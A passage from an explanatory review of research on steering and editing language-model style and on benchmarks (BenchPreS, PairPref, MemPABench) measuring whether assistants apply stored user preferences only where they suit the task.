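| Prompt alone | 1.060 | 72.8% |
| DIAL alone, α = 1 | 0.672 | 44.4% |
| DIAL alone, α = 2 | 0.993 | 53.8% |
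| Prompt and DIAL, α = 1 | 1.188 | 76.9% |

DIAL came much closer to prompting on personas, scoring 91.4 out of 100 at α = 2, compared with 92.5 for prompting. Precise format rules seem to need to be written out in the prompt.

Raising the setting too far can also make results worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding DIAL to the prompt raised the share of IFEval prompts passed from 73.6% to 78.0% at α = 0.5, but lowered it to 71.2% at α = 2. High settings can make replies less coherent, too.

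Users can't recognise the adherence level in the reply. For "keep it short", α = 1.5 doesn't correspond to any number of words, so a user would still have to try several levels and compare the replies. Scores for relevance and fluency also don't show whether a more Shakespearean reply becomes longer or vaguer, the sort of side effect that Chang and colleagues measured.

### Editing a style into the model

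Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, change the model itself. They run 10,000 ordinary requests with and without a system prompt for a style, such as "poetic", and average the difference in the model's activations. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the style direction r. They then edit the weight matrices W that write into the model's main stream of activations:

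$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} W$$

The added term is the part of each matrix's output that points along r. With α = 1.2, that part becomes 2.2 times as large and the rest stays the same. The edit requires no training and takes up no room in the conversation. Adding directions together can combine styles, for example to make a model both pessimistic and poetic.

GPT-4o graded replies from Llama 3 8B in eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap:

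| Method | Quality (1 to 10) | Replies in the right style |
|---|---|---|
| No style | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of replies | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit, α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit, best α for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, then fine-tuning | 7.95 | 96% |

Xu and Sheng write that the edit produces much better adherence than a system prompt at similar quality, but in their own results the edit had worse adherence and the quality differed. The edit did beat the system prompt for mixed styles, scoring 95% against 75% on the combination of pessimistic and poetic.

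The edit is also a poor way to adjust a style by degrees. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, and lowering α slightly, to 1.0, more than halved adherence and made the replies much worse.

It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by about 3.4 points for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on six other tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1.3 points each. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edited models are slightly more likely to state unverified claims with confidence.

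The edit's clearest advantage was in long conversations. In a test with an 8,192-token context window, the software deleted the oldest text when space ran out. Around turn 36 it deleted the system prompt, and adherence dropped to zero, while the edited model stayed above 98%. But a product can avoid that failure more simply by never deleting its system prompt.

### Jokes for the court clerk

An edited model uses its style in everything it writes, which is a fault when the style suits only some texts. For example, a user who enjoys jokes and emoji in everyday chat may ask for a letter to a court clerk requesting more time to file a document. The letter should be plain, and the user shouldn't have to switch off a setting first.

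*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented users and 39 formal writing tasks, such as explaining a tax discrepancy or applying for a loan. The assistant's memory held about 152 facts and preferences for each user, including five preferences about the reply: a role, a style, a tone, a marker such as emoji or bold text, and a nickname. The researchers based these five categories on ChatGPT's personality options.

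Three annotators decided which preferences suited each task, and the benchmark kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a task and 3.3 didn't. A judge model then checked which preferences appeared in the reply, which gives two rates:

$$\text{misapplication} = \frac{\text{unsuitable preferences applied}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}} \qquad \text{appropriate application} = \frac{\text{suitable preferences applied}}{\text{all suitable preferences}}$$

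A model that ignored the task would have about the same score on both. An ideal one would score 0% and 100%. The researchers tested the models with an ordinary memory prompt and again with a prompt that told them to use only the preferences that suited the task:

| Model | Misapplied, ordinary prompt | Properly applied, ordinary prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Properly applied, selective prompt |
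|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, formal letters contained an average of about 1.4 preferences that didn't belong when GPT-5.2 wrote them, and about 2.9 when Gemini 3 Pro did. Models wrote a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian, formatted a legal dispute as a school newsletter, and signed an insurance letter "Rambo". Nicknames and markers such as emoji were especially hard to keep out. Every model could list all the preferences when asked, so forgetting didn't cause these errors.

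Some letters also served their purpose less well. On a 1-to-5 scale for task completion, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.86 without stored preferences to 3.75 with them, while GPT-5.2's score didn't fall.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues conclude that models increase or decrease their use of all preferences together, because those that apply more of the suitable ones also apply more of the unsuitable ones. The ten models as a group fit this pattern. Mistral 7B, for example, had a misapplication rate of only 38.5%, but its proper application rate was only 49.8%. However, the four models in the table had almost the same rate of proper application, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. The selective prompt also reduced Gemini's misapplication by 74 points while reducing its proper application by only four. So the trade-off exists but is often small, and much of the failure comes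 from models treating a stored preference as an order unless told otherwise.

Reasoning before answering made Qwen3 235B apply more preferences of both kinds. With the selective prompt, however, the model did better on both measures with reasoning than without it. Reasoning seems to help with this judgment mainly when the prompt asks the model to make it.

### The same preference in two situations

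BenchPreS uses obvious cases and older models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests newer models on subtler cases, but its preferences are about what an assistant recommends, not how it writes, so its results are only indirect evidence about style.

Each of the 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation. In one pair, the user likes only mouth-numbingly hot food and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The preference should guide only the first answer.

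The models first chose among four prepared replies, then answered freely. The selectivity score for the choices is

$$\Delta = P(\text{preference used} \mid \text{it fits}) - P(\text{preference used} \mid \text{it doesn't fit})$$

An assistant that always uses the preference gets zero, and so does one that never uses it. A pair counts as a success only if both answers suit their situations. These are the results for four of the eight models:

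| Model | Chosen when it fits | Chosen when it doesn't fit | Pairs with both choices right | Pairs with both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 3.6% |

When writing freely, each of the eight models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn when choosing from prepared replies, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

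Written answers are scored harshly. Even a slight trace of the preference in the wrong situation counts as a failure, so a medium-hot dish for the shared bowl might fail. The researchers also left out answers that offered one option for each situation, although a user might well find such an answer helpful. The gap between choosing and writing is too large for these rules to explain fully, but the percentages shouldn't be read as everyday failure rates.

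A stricter prompt reduced Claude Opus 5's wrong choices from 11.5% to 3.6%, but seven of the eight models also became less likely to choose the preference when it did fit. The prompt raised the success rate of GPT-6 Astra's written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a preference as a requirement and work out how to satisfy it before considering whether it applies.

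### Terse at work, detailed at home

A preference can also depend on whether a request is for work or personal life, and it can change over time. MemPABench, the benchmark introduced in *Why Bother Me Again?*, follows four simulated users through 99 sessions over four months. Each user has separate work and personal settings for 14 assistant habits, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. The two settings differ in 18 of the 56 user-habit pairs. Five settings per user change during the four months, after something goes wrong.

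The users never name a setting, so the assistant has to learn it from their reactions. The benchmark then scores three things:

- how often the assistant picks the right setting
- how often it picks correctly for both work and personal life when the two differ
- how often it picks correctly both before and after a change

The averages over four models were:

| What the assistant has | Right setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
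|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| A file of notes, always in the input | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct setting, stated outright | not averaged | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Guessing would give 45.2% in the first column. Search hardly helped because it retrieved the topics of earlier sessions, not how the user wanted to be treated. The notes file helped the assistant keep up with changes but not keep the two contexts apart. In 27% of the relevant pairs, the assistant carried a setting from one context into the other. For example, one user asked in a personal session to handle one task at a time, and the assistant noted this as a general rule and followed it at work. Only 18 pairs test this, so the fall from 21.8% to 14.4% is uncertain.

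With a settings page, the user states a preference, so the assistant doesn't have to learn it, but it can still apply it too strongly or too weakly. When the researchers told the assistants the correct setting, they nearly always selected it, but their replies didn't always follow it. For five settings, including "terse" and one that hides the assistant's reasoning, 60% of replies followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25. After selecting the setting that hides its reasoning, one assistant still gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".
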